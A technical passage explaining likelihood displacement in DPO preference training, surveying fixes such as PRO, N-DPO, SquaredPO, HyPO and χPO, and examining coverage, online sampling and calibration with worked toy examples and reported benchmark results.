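The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ measures how much raising the likelihood of one response also raises the other's, and it is usually positive in fine-tuning. Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6, so their inner product is 1.2. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.2d and that of the rejected one by −2.8d. The gap between them grows by 2.6d, so the loss improves even though both responses become less likely.

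The preferred response falls whenever the inner product is larger than ‖s_w‖². Researchers disagree about what usually makes it so large.

**Similar representations.** A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, called a hidden embedding, and scores each candidate for the next token by the inner product of h with that token's own vector. In an invented one-dimensional example, the vectors are 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and h starts at 0, so the three are equally likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. Once h reaches −1, the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.333 to 0.114 and that of "Never" to 0.042, while that of "Yes" has risen to 0.844. The loss has still improved, because "No" is now more likely than "Never".

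Razin and colleagues saw this in three real models, which they trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other spellings, such as lowercase "yes". Because these tests used one prompt at a time and one-token responses, they show that displacement doesn't require long responses or conflicts between training examples. It also occurred in models that had skipped the usual initial fine-tuning on good answers.

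For longer responses, they derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). With H⁺ as the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and H⁻ as the sum along the rejected one, it is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

This has the same form as the condition above, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained on separate subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in those at the low end. Edit distance, an earlier proposal that counts changes in the wording, didn't predict the falls. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame similar pairs but measure similarity differently, so they agree less than they seem to. CHES reflects length as well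 as meaning. Pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected response, because nearly all the inner products between embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them.

One explanation is gradient imbalance. *3D-Properties* (2024) compares how steeply the loss changes with each response's probability. The slope for the rejected response divided by the slope for the preferred one is π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x), which grows as training succeeds. *InfoPO* (2025) makes the same argument and concludes that updates to the rejected response become extremely large, which lowers the probability of the tokens that the two responses share.

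This overstates the problem, because training adjusts parameters rather than probabilities. DPO gives the log-probabilities of both responses the same weight, d, which shrinks as the gap grows. A milder imbalance remains because the log-probability of a nearly certain token hardly responds to changes in the token scores, while that of a very unlikely token has a gradient of length between 1 and √2. s_l therefore tends to grow relative to s_w as the rejected response's tokens become unlikely, which makes it easier for the inner product to exceed ‖s_w‖².

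**Softmax squeezing.** Guo and colleagues also cite work by Ren and Sutherland on a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training lowers a response's probability. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and one gradient step of size 1 pushes down the last. The step changes their scores by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle token loses about half its probability, even though the step targeted only the last token. A preferred response that uses the middle token in a similar context can therefore become less likely too.

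These explanations are compatible, since each describes how an update that makes one response less likely can also make another less likely. The evidence is strongest for CHES, because it predicted which training pairs would cause displacement.

### When refusals become compliance

Displacement matters most when few responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues trained the chat models Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

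Gemma and Llama already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both candidates were refusals. On those prompts, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as in the "No" and "Never" test. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts. A reward for helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the training rewarded only refusals.

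Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in the preferred response's likelihood and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly raises that likelihood also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. DPO on human-labeled responses from a wider range of models caused no such drop.

These 2024 experiments on small models show that displacement can undo safety training, but not that it usually does. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. Math is riskier because few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists four papers in which DPO tended to hurt performance on math and reasoning.

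### How much of the fall is correct?

One reply is that preferred responses should become less likely in some cases. A's correct probability falls from 0.5 to 0.476 because C is better. More generally, the average implicit reward over the reference policy's own responses is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference policy. If developers have already fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, those responses may be typical of what it writes, in which case some decline in their probability is almost unavoidable.

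The reply is right about the optimum, but the A–B data give no reason to lower A's probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability if its true win rate is above the rate that the policy implies. At the start of training, the policy implies 50% for every pair. A beats B 67% of the time, so the data support raising A's probability. If people also compared A with C, and more often than with B, A's average win rate would be below 50% and a step down would reflect the data. With only A–B comparisons, a fall comes from shared parameters, and it would stop at 0.476 only by chance.

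Whether a preferred response has become less likely also depends on the baseline. In a test on vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first and then fell to about +2, while the implicit reward of the rejected responses fell to −25. The paper calls this displacement, but a positive implicit reward means the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference policy. Razin and colleagues' definition compares the end of training with the beginning, so it doesn't count a fall from a peak that ends above the starting level.

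By contrast, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found a fall that never leveled off. They trained Llama-3-8B for four passes through a set of paired summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. Over the same period, the model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 51.8% to 34.7%. A modest correct adjustment would have leveled off without making the summaries worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that displacement also occurs on test data, which the model hasn't trained on.

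### Treating every unseen response as a tie

Guo and colleagues trace underdetermination to a part of the loss that standard DPO computes on too few responses. Take DPO's loss averaged over pairs from a distribution µ. They prove that it has the same gradient as

−β E[ s(y) log π_θ(y) ] + ½ E[ KL( ½ ‖ σ(r_θ(y₁) − r_θ(y₂)) ) ]

Here s(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from µ, minus ½. The first term, the optimizer, pushes up the probability of responses that win more than half the time. The second term, the regularizer, compares 50% with the probability the policy implies that one response in each pair beats the other. If µ gives every response nonzero probability, the regularizer is zero only when the policy equals the reference.

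Standard DPO computes both the optimizer and the regularizer from the labeled responses alone, and neither term determines those responses' total probability. The scores s(y) average to zero, so adding the same amount to every labeled response's log-probability leaves the optimizer unchanged. It also leaves the regularizer unchanged, because that term contains only differences between responses. But the regularizer uses no labels, so it can be computed on unlabeled responses too. Guo and colleagues prove that if it covers all responses and an optimum exists, π/π_ref equals the same constant k for every unseen response. The ratio is above k for labeled responses with positive scores and below k for those with negative scores, so the objective now constrains the labeled responses' total probability.

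Summing over every response is impossible, so their method, PRO, lumps all the unlabeled ones into a single "hyper response". The probability of the hyper response is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses, whose probabilities DPO already computes. They prove that this shortcut gives each labeled response the same optimal probability as the full sum would. Its only drawback is that the method can't distinguish one unlabeled response from another.

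For paired data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which every labeled response ties with the hyper response. Because of these ties, a finite optimum exists even with one label per pair. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a chain of wins leads from any response to any other, as Ford's condition requires.

PRO assumes these ties. If it gives A, B and C equal weight in the toy case, the optimal probabilities are 0.588, 0.225 and 0.188. This optimum is unique, but A's probability rises when it should fall, because PRO treats C as average when C actually beats A two times in three. For real texts, the hyper response has nearly all the probability under both policies, so its implicit reward is close to zero. Tying each labeled response to it pulls that response's implicit reward toward zero, much as NCA's separate terms do.

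Guo and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, PRO scored 20.2 and DPO 18.4. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. PRO also scored higher on MT-Bench, with 6.06 to DPO's 5.52. The two were close on the other benchmarks.

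With a Pythia model, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped, while PRO's stayed steady. Guo and colleagues read the growing length as a sign of underdetermination. But the average length of answers also rose from 113.6 to 235.6 with KTO, which doesn't compare responses in pairs, so the growth must have other causes too.

### Holding the pair's total steady

A more direct remedy is to penalize changes in the total. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add this term to the loss:

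λ ( log [ (π̄_θ(y_w) + π̄_θ(y_l)) / (π̄_ref(y_w) + π̄_ref(y_l)) ] )²

The bar means the geometric mean probability per token, which is the probability raised to the power 1/length. Using these averages in the main loss as well gives N-DPO.

They attribute displacement to a lack of normalization in the implicit reward. But the policy's probabilities always sum to one, as they acknowledge, so the penalty instead adds a preference for the old total. With plain probabilities, the penalty would move the toy case toward m = 0.8, where J is 0.666, and away from the optimum at 0.619.

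Averaging per token also makes the penalty track the pair's total probability less closely. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and an average probability of 0.50 per token. If the preferred response's average rises to 0.52 and the rejected one's falls to 0.48, the penalty is zero, even though the preferred response is now about 50 times as likely and the pair's total probability is about 25 times as large.

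Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. They applied the penalty to DPO and to SimPO, a related method that uses no reference policy and scores responses by average log-probability per token. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change from the starting model on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 with penalty | Benchmark change | Benchmark change with penalty |
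|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 21.72 | 24.97 | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SimPO | 26.74 | 25.54 | +1.14 | +3.69 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 23.66 | 25.48 | −2.80 | −0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 26.34 | 26.05 | −3.27 | −3.41 |
| OLMo-7B | DPO | 8.96 | 9.88 | −1.58 | +0.72 |
| OLMo-7B | SimPO | 5.15 | 8.70 | −0.73 | −4.81 |

N-DPO beats DPO on both measures for all three models. The results for SimPO are mixed, and on OLMo the penalty improved chat but considerably lowered benchmark scores. The paper's text reports an AlpacaEval 2 gain of over 20% for Llama, but the gain calculated from the scores in its main table is 15%.

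It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the penalty, because DPO and N-DPO also differ in length normalization, β and learning rate. In a separate test on Llama, length normalization without the penalty scored 28.50, and adding the penalty raised the score to 29.41, which suggests the penalty contributed about a point. Even that is uncertain, because the N-DPO scores in that test's table don't match the main results for any of the three models.

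One of the accuracy figures also looks like a misprint. The paper reports that with Mistral, N-DPO ranks 94.28% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 80.73% for DPO. But 94.28 is also that model's score on the first version of AlpacaEval, and its ranking accuracy in another table is 83% to 85%. The row seems to have shifted by one column. If so, the UltraFeedback figure should be 81.94%, a small improvement over DPO.

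The paper's most useful finding may be that much of a response's lost probability can come from a few tokens. After DPO on Llama, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst token in a response had typically dropped by about 10. One such drop makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. Most of each response is nearly unaffected, which helps explain how a model can write better answers while the preferred responses become much less likely. In the Mistral and OLMo data, the most common outliers included line breaks and full stops.

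N-DPO made these extreme drops much smaller on Llama, but they got worse on Mistral, where the average outlier went from −4.1 to −6.0 and the most extreme from −22.6 to −40.3. N-DPO's learning rate was three times as high there, which may be the reason, but the results don't show that the penalty controls outliers in general.

### Changing the penalty on departures

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalizes departures from the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset. This objective has a very different optimum from the usual one. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as a response in the dataset, the optimal policy gives the response in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

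In the toy case, this alternative optimum is 0.092 for A, 0.028 for B and 0.880 for C. The ratio of A to B is again 10:3, so DPO's loss is the same as for the tilted distribution. DPO won't necessarily reach this optimum. In the group's runs, a larger β still kept the policy closer to the reference, although the loss doesn't directly require this for unseen responses. To address the problem, they constrain how far the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses can move. They report better scores than DPO on MT-Bench with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

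Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence from the reference with Σ π_ref f(t), where t = π/π_ref, without adding a term to the loss. KL corresponds to f(t) = t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e. A penalty that covers only the responses in the data is therefore lowest when those responses have lost 63% of their reference probability. To resist displacement, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. A second condition, that the slope of f goes to −∞ as t approaches zero, allows Z(x) to cancel as it does in DPO. The function doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work assumed it did.

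SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. This replaces the implicit reward β log t with β(log t)/t. Because of the division by t, the less probable a response becomes, the more any further drop changes its implicit reward. Shifting the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by the same amount now changes the loss, so the objective is no longer underdetermined in the strict sense.

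One comparison still gives only one equation for two unknowns. With β = 1, a policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.192, 0.308) and one with (0.05, 0.029, 0.921) both fit the A–B comparisons perfectly. Pipano and colleagues say they have proved that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

In their experiment with summaries, they compared each trained model with the one it started from:

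| Passes through the data | DPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's collapse, but its summaries are barely better than the original model's. The preferred summaries still became less likely, though by less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries whose likelihood fell in the first pass, only 4.21% became less likely in every later pass.

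### Rebalancing the two gradients

Chen, Wu and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the weights on the two gradients. DPO weights them equally. If the preferred response's gradient has r times the weight of the rejected one's, and ρ is the cosine between them, then the preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

ρ ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ r ≤ (1/ρ) ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, it runs from 1.2 to 3.33. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses become less likely. With a ratio above the band, both would become more likely. The band narrows as the gradients become more aligned, and vanishes when the cosine ρ reaches 1.

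Their method, reward calibration, rescales the gradients to keep r near ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it sets r to 2, and the changes become +0.57d for the preferred response and −1.13d for the rejected one. The method adds little training time because it estimates the gradient lengths from the last layer. Training a Mistral model with lightweight adapters took 11.4 hours instead of 11.

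Applying calibration to DPO raised that model's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated model scored about as well as guessing on two multiple-choice tests, and its scores on three benchmarks were identical to those of a different method that had failed badly. The uncalibrated result probably came from a broken run or a recording error, so the 12-point gain is weak evidence of how much calibration helps ordinary DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had trained normally, calibration added 0.5 points. On Mistral, it changed the scores of several other methods that already worked well by less than 0.2 points.

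The band describes one pair at one moment. It determines the direction of each change but not where training should stop. In the toy case with only A–B comparisons, staying inside the band would keep A's probability at or above 0.5, but the correct value is 0.476.

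## What happens to responses that the data never covered?

Comparing response A with response B doesn't determine the probability of a third response, C. The harm depends on how far training can move the policy toward responses that the data rarely or never include. Coverage coefficients, from reinforcement learning theory, measure how much an error that is small on the training data can grow when the policy moves toward such responses.

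### Three coverage coefficients

If the reference policy supplies the training responses, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is how often a policy π gives a response relative to how often that response appears in the data. All three coefficients are computed from this ratio.

The global coefficient is the largest ratio that any policy could have for any response. A policy could give the rarest response every time, so the coefficient is 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. For A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 5. For the 40-token texts of the first section, it is at least 10¹⁸⁸.

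The local coefficient covers only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The tilted distribution in the toy case has a divergence of 0.116. Policies with a divergence of up to 0.12 can raise C's probability to about 0.415, so the local coefficient is 2.1.

The single-policy coefficient is the average ratio over one policy's own responses:

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x)

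It is 1 for the reference policy, 1.25 for the tilted distribution and 5 for a policy that always answers C.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference almost never gives, making that response 400,000 times as likely as under the reference. The KL divergence is only 0.12, but the single-policy coefficient is about 4,000.

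### Why sampling from the policy helps

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with RLHF, in which the policy generates responses during training and the KL penalty applies to those responses. They assume that both methods have learned the rewards with a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses. They then bound how far J, the average reward minus the KL penalty, falls short of its optimum:

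DPO: J(π*) − J(π) = O(C_global √ε)

RLHF: J(π*) − J(π) = O(C_local √ε)

The local coefficient here covers policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute value a learned reward can take. The normalizing constant keeps RLHF's policy within that limit. The policy's KL divergence is E_π[r]/β − log Z(x), and log Z(x) is at least the reference policy's average reward divided by β. The divergence is therefore at most the difference between the two policies' average rewards, divided by β, which cannot exceed 2R′/β.

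DPO has no such limit. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the reference policy can produce y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose DPO's rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low, and β = 0.1. Each response then has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The optimal probabilities of y₁ and y₂ add up to one, so the other 9.5% goes to y₃. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore infinite and J is −∞, although the mean squared error of the rewards is only 0.0001. This happens even though the counterexample gives DPO the correct value of β log Z(x), which its loss normally cancels.

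A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite. If the reference policy gave y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, y₃ would add about 22 to the KL divergence and lower J by about 2.2, which is still a large loss for such a small error in the rewards.

The comparison assumes that RLHF's rewards are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward model could output arbitrarily large values, but developers usually clip or normalize rewards. The limit of 2R′/β can also be loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, it is 40, and policies that far from the reference can have enormous ratios. RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it is useful only if the local coefficient is moderate.

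The hybrid method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss and adds λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which it estimates from responses that the current policy generates and that need no labels. The win rates in the table come from GPT-4's judgments, the summaries are of Reddit posts, and the chat model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4-billion-parameter model: win rate (%) | 42.2 | 46.4 |
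| Same model: KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter model: win rate (%) | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| Same model: KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Chat: MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results are easier to interpret, because in the chat experiment HyPO also had a penalty on length. On MT-Bench, where the model scored 8.10 before training, HyPO only avoided a drop in score. Generating responses also takes time. One pass through the chat data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

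HyPO makes the policy less arbitrary, but it can't determine the value of an unseen response. With only A–B comparisons and a very small λ, it would yield the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the data. C has a probability of 0.208 under that policy, compared with 0.381 under the tilted distribution.

### When the network generalizes correctly

These bounds treat each response separately, but a network can learn about one response from others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features, where y₁ is (1, 0), y₂ is (½, ½) and y₃ is (0, 1). Suppose the reward is 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the coefficients the other way round, which would make y₃ the worst response and contradict its conclusion.) Comparing y₁ with y₂ shows that moving from the first feature to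 the second raises the reward, so a policy built on these features will favor y₃ even though it isn't in the training data. If each response starts with probability one third and β = 1, the optimal policy gives y₃ a probability of 98.9%, so here both training responses should become less likely.

They also ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, with data covering 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which wasn't among the 50. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though there was no evidence that any of those responses were good.

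The data therefore need to cover only the features that determine reward, which is far easier than covering every text. But nobody knows which features a large network uses, or whether a pattern in the data also holds outside the data.

### Minimizers that abandon the training data

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* constructs the DPO minimizers mentioned earlier, which give nearly all their probability to unseen responses. Suppose that no response appears in more than one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy can set every response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero, provided that the preferred ones shrink more slowly or not at all. If the reference policy gives both responses in a pair the same probability and β = 0.1, probabilities of 10⁻⁹ for the preferred response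 and 10⁻³⁰ for the rejected one give a loss of 0.008.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that this result applies only to policies with a separate, unconstrained parameter for each response. Real networks share parameters across responses, but sharing doesn't always help. The distillation paper's second construction shows this with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one score and ignores word order.

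A model with a vocabulary of four words, "good", "bad", "clear" and "answer", is trained to prefer "good clear answer" to "bad clear answer". The shared words cancel, so training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The probability of the preferred response starts at 1.6%, rises to 2.2%, and then falls. When the score of "good" reaches 3, the preferred response has a probability of 0.2% and "good good good" has 75%, because the model has learned to favor the word that distinguished the two responses.

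The paper's remedy is to train an ordinary reward model first and then fit the policy to its reward gaps. For any two responses, the distillation loss is

[ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β log( π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log( π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ]²

The reward model's outputs are finite, so the loss no longer pushes the gap toward infinity. Z(x) cancels here as it does in DPO. If the rewards are correct and the training pairs include every possible pair of responses, the minimum is the tilted distribution. If they include only A and B, the loss still doesn't determine the total probability of A and B. Distillation removes the need for human labels, so developers can generate as many pairs as they can score.

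A "pessimistic" version also penalizes KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which grows when the policy assigns low probability to responses that the reference gives often. When there are several reward models, this version trains the policy on each batch to match whichever reward model it already matches best.

The main experiments tested biased labels rather than missing responses. They used sets of summary comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. When it won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models usually did best. On a dialogue dataset without this bias, the gain was small: the ensemble method beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Adding the pessimistic penalty directly to DPO had no advantage over distillation. These results support using an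 explicit reward model, but they provide little evidence about how well distillation handles uncovered responses.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for fixed data. Their argument starts from how reward errors carry over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|error| ≤ √( C^π × E_ref[error²] )

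In the earlier example with C^π = 4,000, a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the reference policy's responses could become an average error of 0.63 on the new policy's. The KL divergence of 0.12 doesn't reflect this possible increase, but the chi-squared divergence does, because it equals (C^π − 1)/2.

Their method, χPO, therefore penalizes the sum of the two divergences. Write t for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The best policy then satisfies

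r(x,y) = β(t + log t) + a constant for the prompt

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one, and it still cancels when two responses are compared. In code, χPO replaces DPO's log t with t + log t and clips very large reward gaps. The added t has little effect when t is small but outweighs log t when t is large. Suppose one very rare response has a reward 1 higher than all the others, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does with the KL penalty alone, but only about 9 times as likely with both penalties.

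Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π′ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( C^π′ log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, R is the largest possible reward, and V bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The policy class must contain the optimum, and β must be set to suit the chosen π′. Matching a policy whose coefficient is 5 takes four times as many comparisons as matching one whose coefficient is 1.25. DPO's bound instead grows with the coefficient of the worst-covered policy in the class, even if the target policy is well covered.

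The guarantee depends on the limit V as well as the loss. With only A–B comparisons, χPO still has one equation for two unknowns. V rules out policies that make A and B extremely unlikely, because the gap between them and C would be too large. The factor e^(2R) can be huge (about 22,000 for R = 5), so the theorem is better evidence of how the error scales than of how many labels a developer needs.

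Their worked example has four responses and n comparisons. The reference gives a₀ a probability of ½, a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. The reward of a₀ is ½. Either a₁ or a₂ has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have 0. There is a fair chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, and then the learner can't tell which is the good one. Suppose it guesses a₂, and the answer is a₁. For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the formulas give:

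| Policy | Probability of a₀ | Probability of a₂ | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 0.401 | 0.596 | 0.201 |
| χPO | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.467 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference because it favors a response that the data doesn't cover, while χPO mostly chooses the safe response. Doubling β would raise DPO's average reward to 0.416, so its failure here is partly due to a poor choice of β. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β, DPO improves far more slowly than χPO as n grows.

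Adding a term that imitates the reference policy's responses, as the pessimistic version of DPO does, is also provably not enough in this example. Earlier guarantees for that approach assumed a convex set of policies, but the policies a neural network can represent don't form one.

In their experiments, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

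| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

In tests of one small model on one task, χPO made no meaningful difference at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. It made training much less sensitive to running too long or setting β too small, though even χPO got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

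### Is the cause the missing constant or the fixed data?

Suppose we knew the true rewards of A and B, and also that Z = 2.1. The weights of A and B are 1.0 and 0.3, so their total probability would be 1.3/2.1, or 0.619, and C would get the rest. Knowing Z would therefore fix this total, which DPO leaves undetermined. If there were many unseen responses, though, Z would give only their combined probability, not how to divide it among them.

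The comparisons between A and B couldn't have determined Z, because Z also depends on the reward of C, which the data never covered. Cancelling Z removes a constraint, but computing Z from fixed data would have required guessing the rewards of unseen responses.

Online DPO allows a test because it uses the same loss and cancels the same constant, but keeps collecting new data. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a person or more often a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the result. As the policy improves, so do the data. In the toy case, 32% of pairs from the reference policy compare C with A or B, and 47% do once the policy reaches the tilted distribution.

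Kim and colleagues prove this for policies with a fixed set of known features. Let C be a coverage coefficient based on those features, R the maximum distance between the starting policy's parameters and the target's, and ε the acceptable error. Up to constant factors and some logarithms, in the worst case offline DPO needs at least C/ε² comparisons, while online DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 100,000 comparisons for offline DPO and about 3,900 for online DPO.

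They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the labeler. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

| Training | Length-controlled | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.97 | 31.37 |
| Offline DPO, 3 passes | 41.26 | 41.18 |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.83 | 37.64 |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.16 | 40.99 |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.44 | 43.54 |

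Online DPO, which used fresh data, scored 4.2 points higher than offline DPO with length correction and 2.4 points higher without it. It was also trained on more distinct labeled responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from sampling from the current policy and how much came from having more data. Offline DPO did better on some other benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, where it scored 57.2 against 55.5.

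A second experiment, on summaries, used a tighter control in which offline DPO made five passes through the same data that online DPO had used in its first round. Over five runs, online DPO improved steadily, while offline DPO leveled off early and got worse after the first pass. The constant cancels in both methods, so cancellation alone can't explain the decline. In these tests, fixed data looks like the larger cause.

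The choice of reference policy still matters when responses are fresh. Kim and colleagues also studied REBEL, which fits reward gaps and uses the latest policy as the new reference in each round, so the tilt compounds. In the toy case, five perfect rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(5r) and give C 93% instead of 38%. In the chat experiment, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8 in round 3 and fell to 42.9 by round 5. A corrected version that accounts for the tilt already applied was still improving at round 5, when it reached 44.1.

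Online sampling doesn't remove the need for coverage either. In Kim and colleagues' theorem, the first batch must already contain about C comparisons, because a policy can't learn from a response it never produces. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) notes that offline and online methods deal with uncertainty about unfamiliar responses in seemingly opposite ways. With fixed data, it is safer to assume that an unfamiliar response is bad. When new labels are available, it can help to assume that the response is good and test it, though this requires collecting preferences throughout training.

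Carefully chosen fixed data can also help. Kim and colleagues describe a method that draws half its responses from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to give as much information as possible about every feature. In theory, the method needs only two rounds, even if the starting policy has very poor coverage. But designing that distribution requires a known list of features for every possible response, which nobody has for open-ended text.

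## Are the trained model's probabilities calibrated?

Fresh data can steer DPO toward better responses, but that doesn't make the trained model's numbers trustworthy. A DPO model produces three kinds of number, and each needs its own test:

- **Preference calibration:** the predicted chance that people prefer one response to another should match how often they do.
- **Reward calibration:** the implicit reward should have the same level and scale as the true reward.
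- **Confidence calibration:** the probability the model gives an answer should match how often such answers are right.

Cancelling Z(x) doesn't harm preference calibration, but it leaves the level of the reward undetermined. Its effect on the model's confidence is harder to establish, because training methods that don't cancel Z(x) also make models overconfident.

### Predicting which response people prefer

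DPO's predictions use only differences between implicit rewards, so Z(x) doesn't affect them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program for testing such predictions. It sorts comparisons into ten bins by predicted chance, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The two responses must be in random order, because if the preferred one always comes first, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin.

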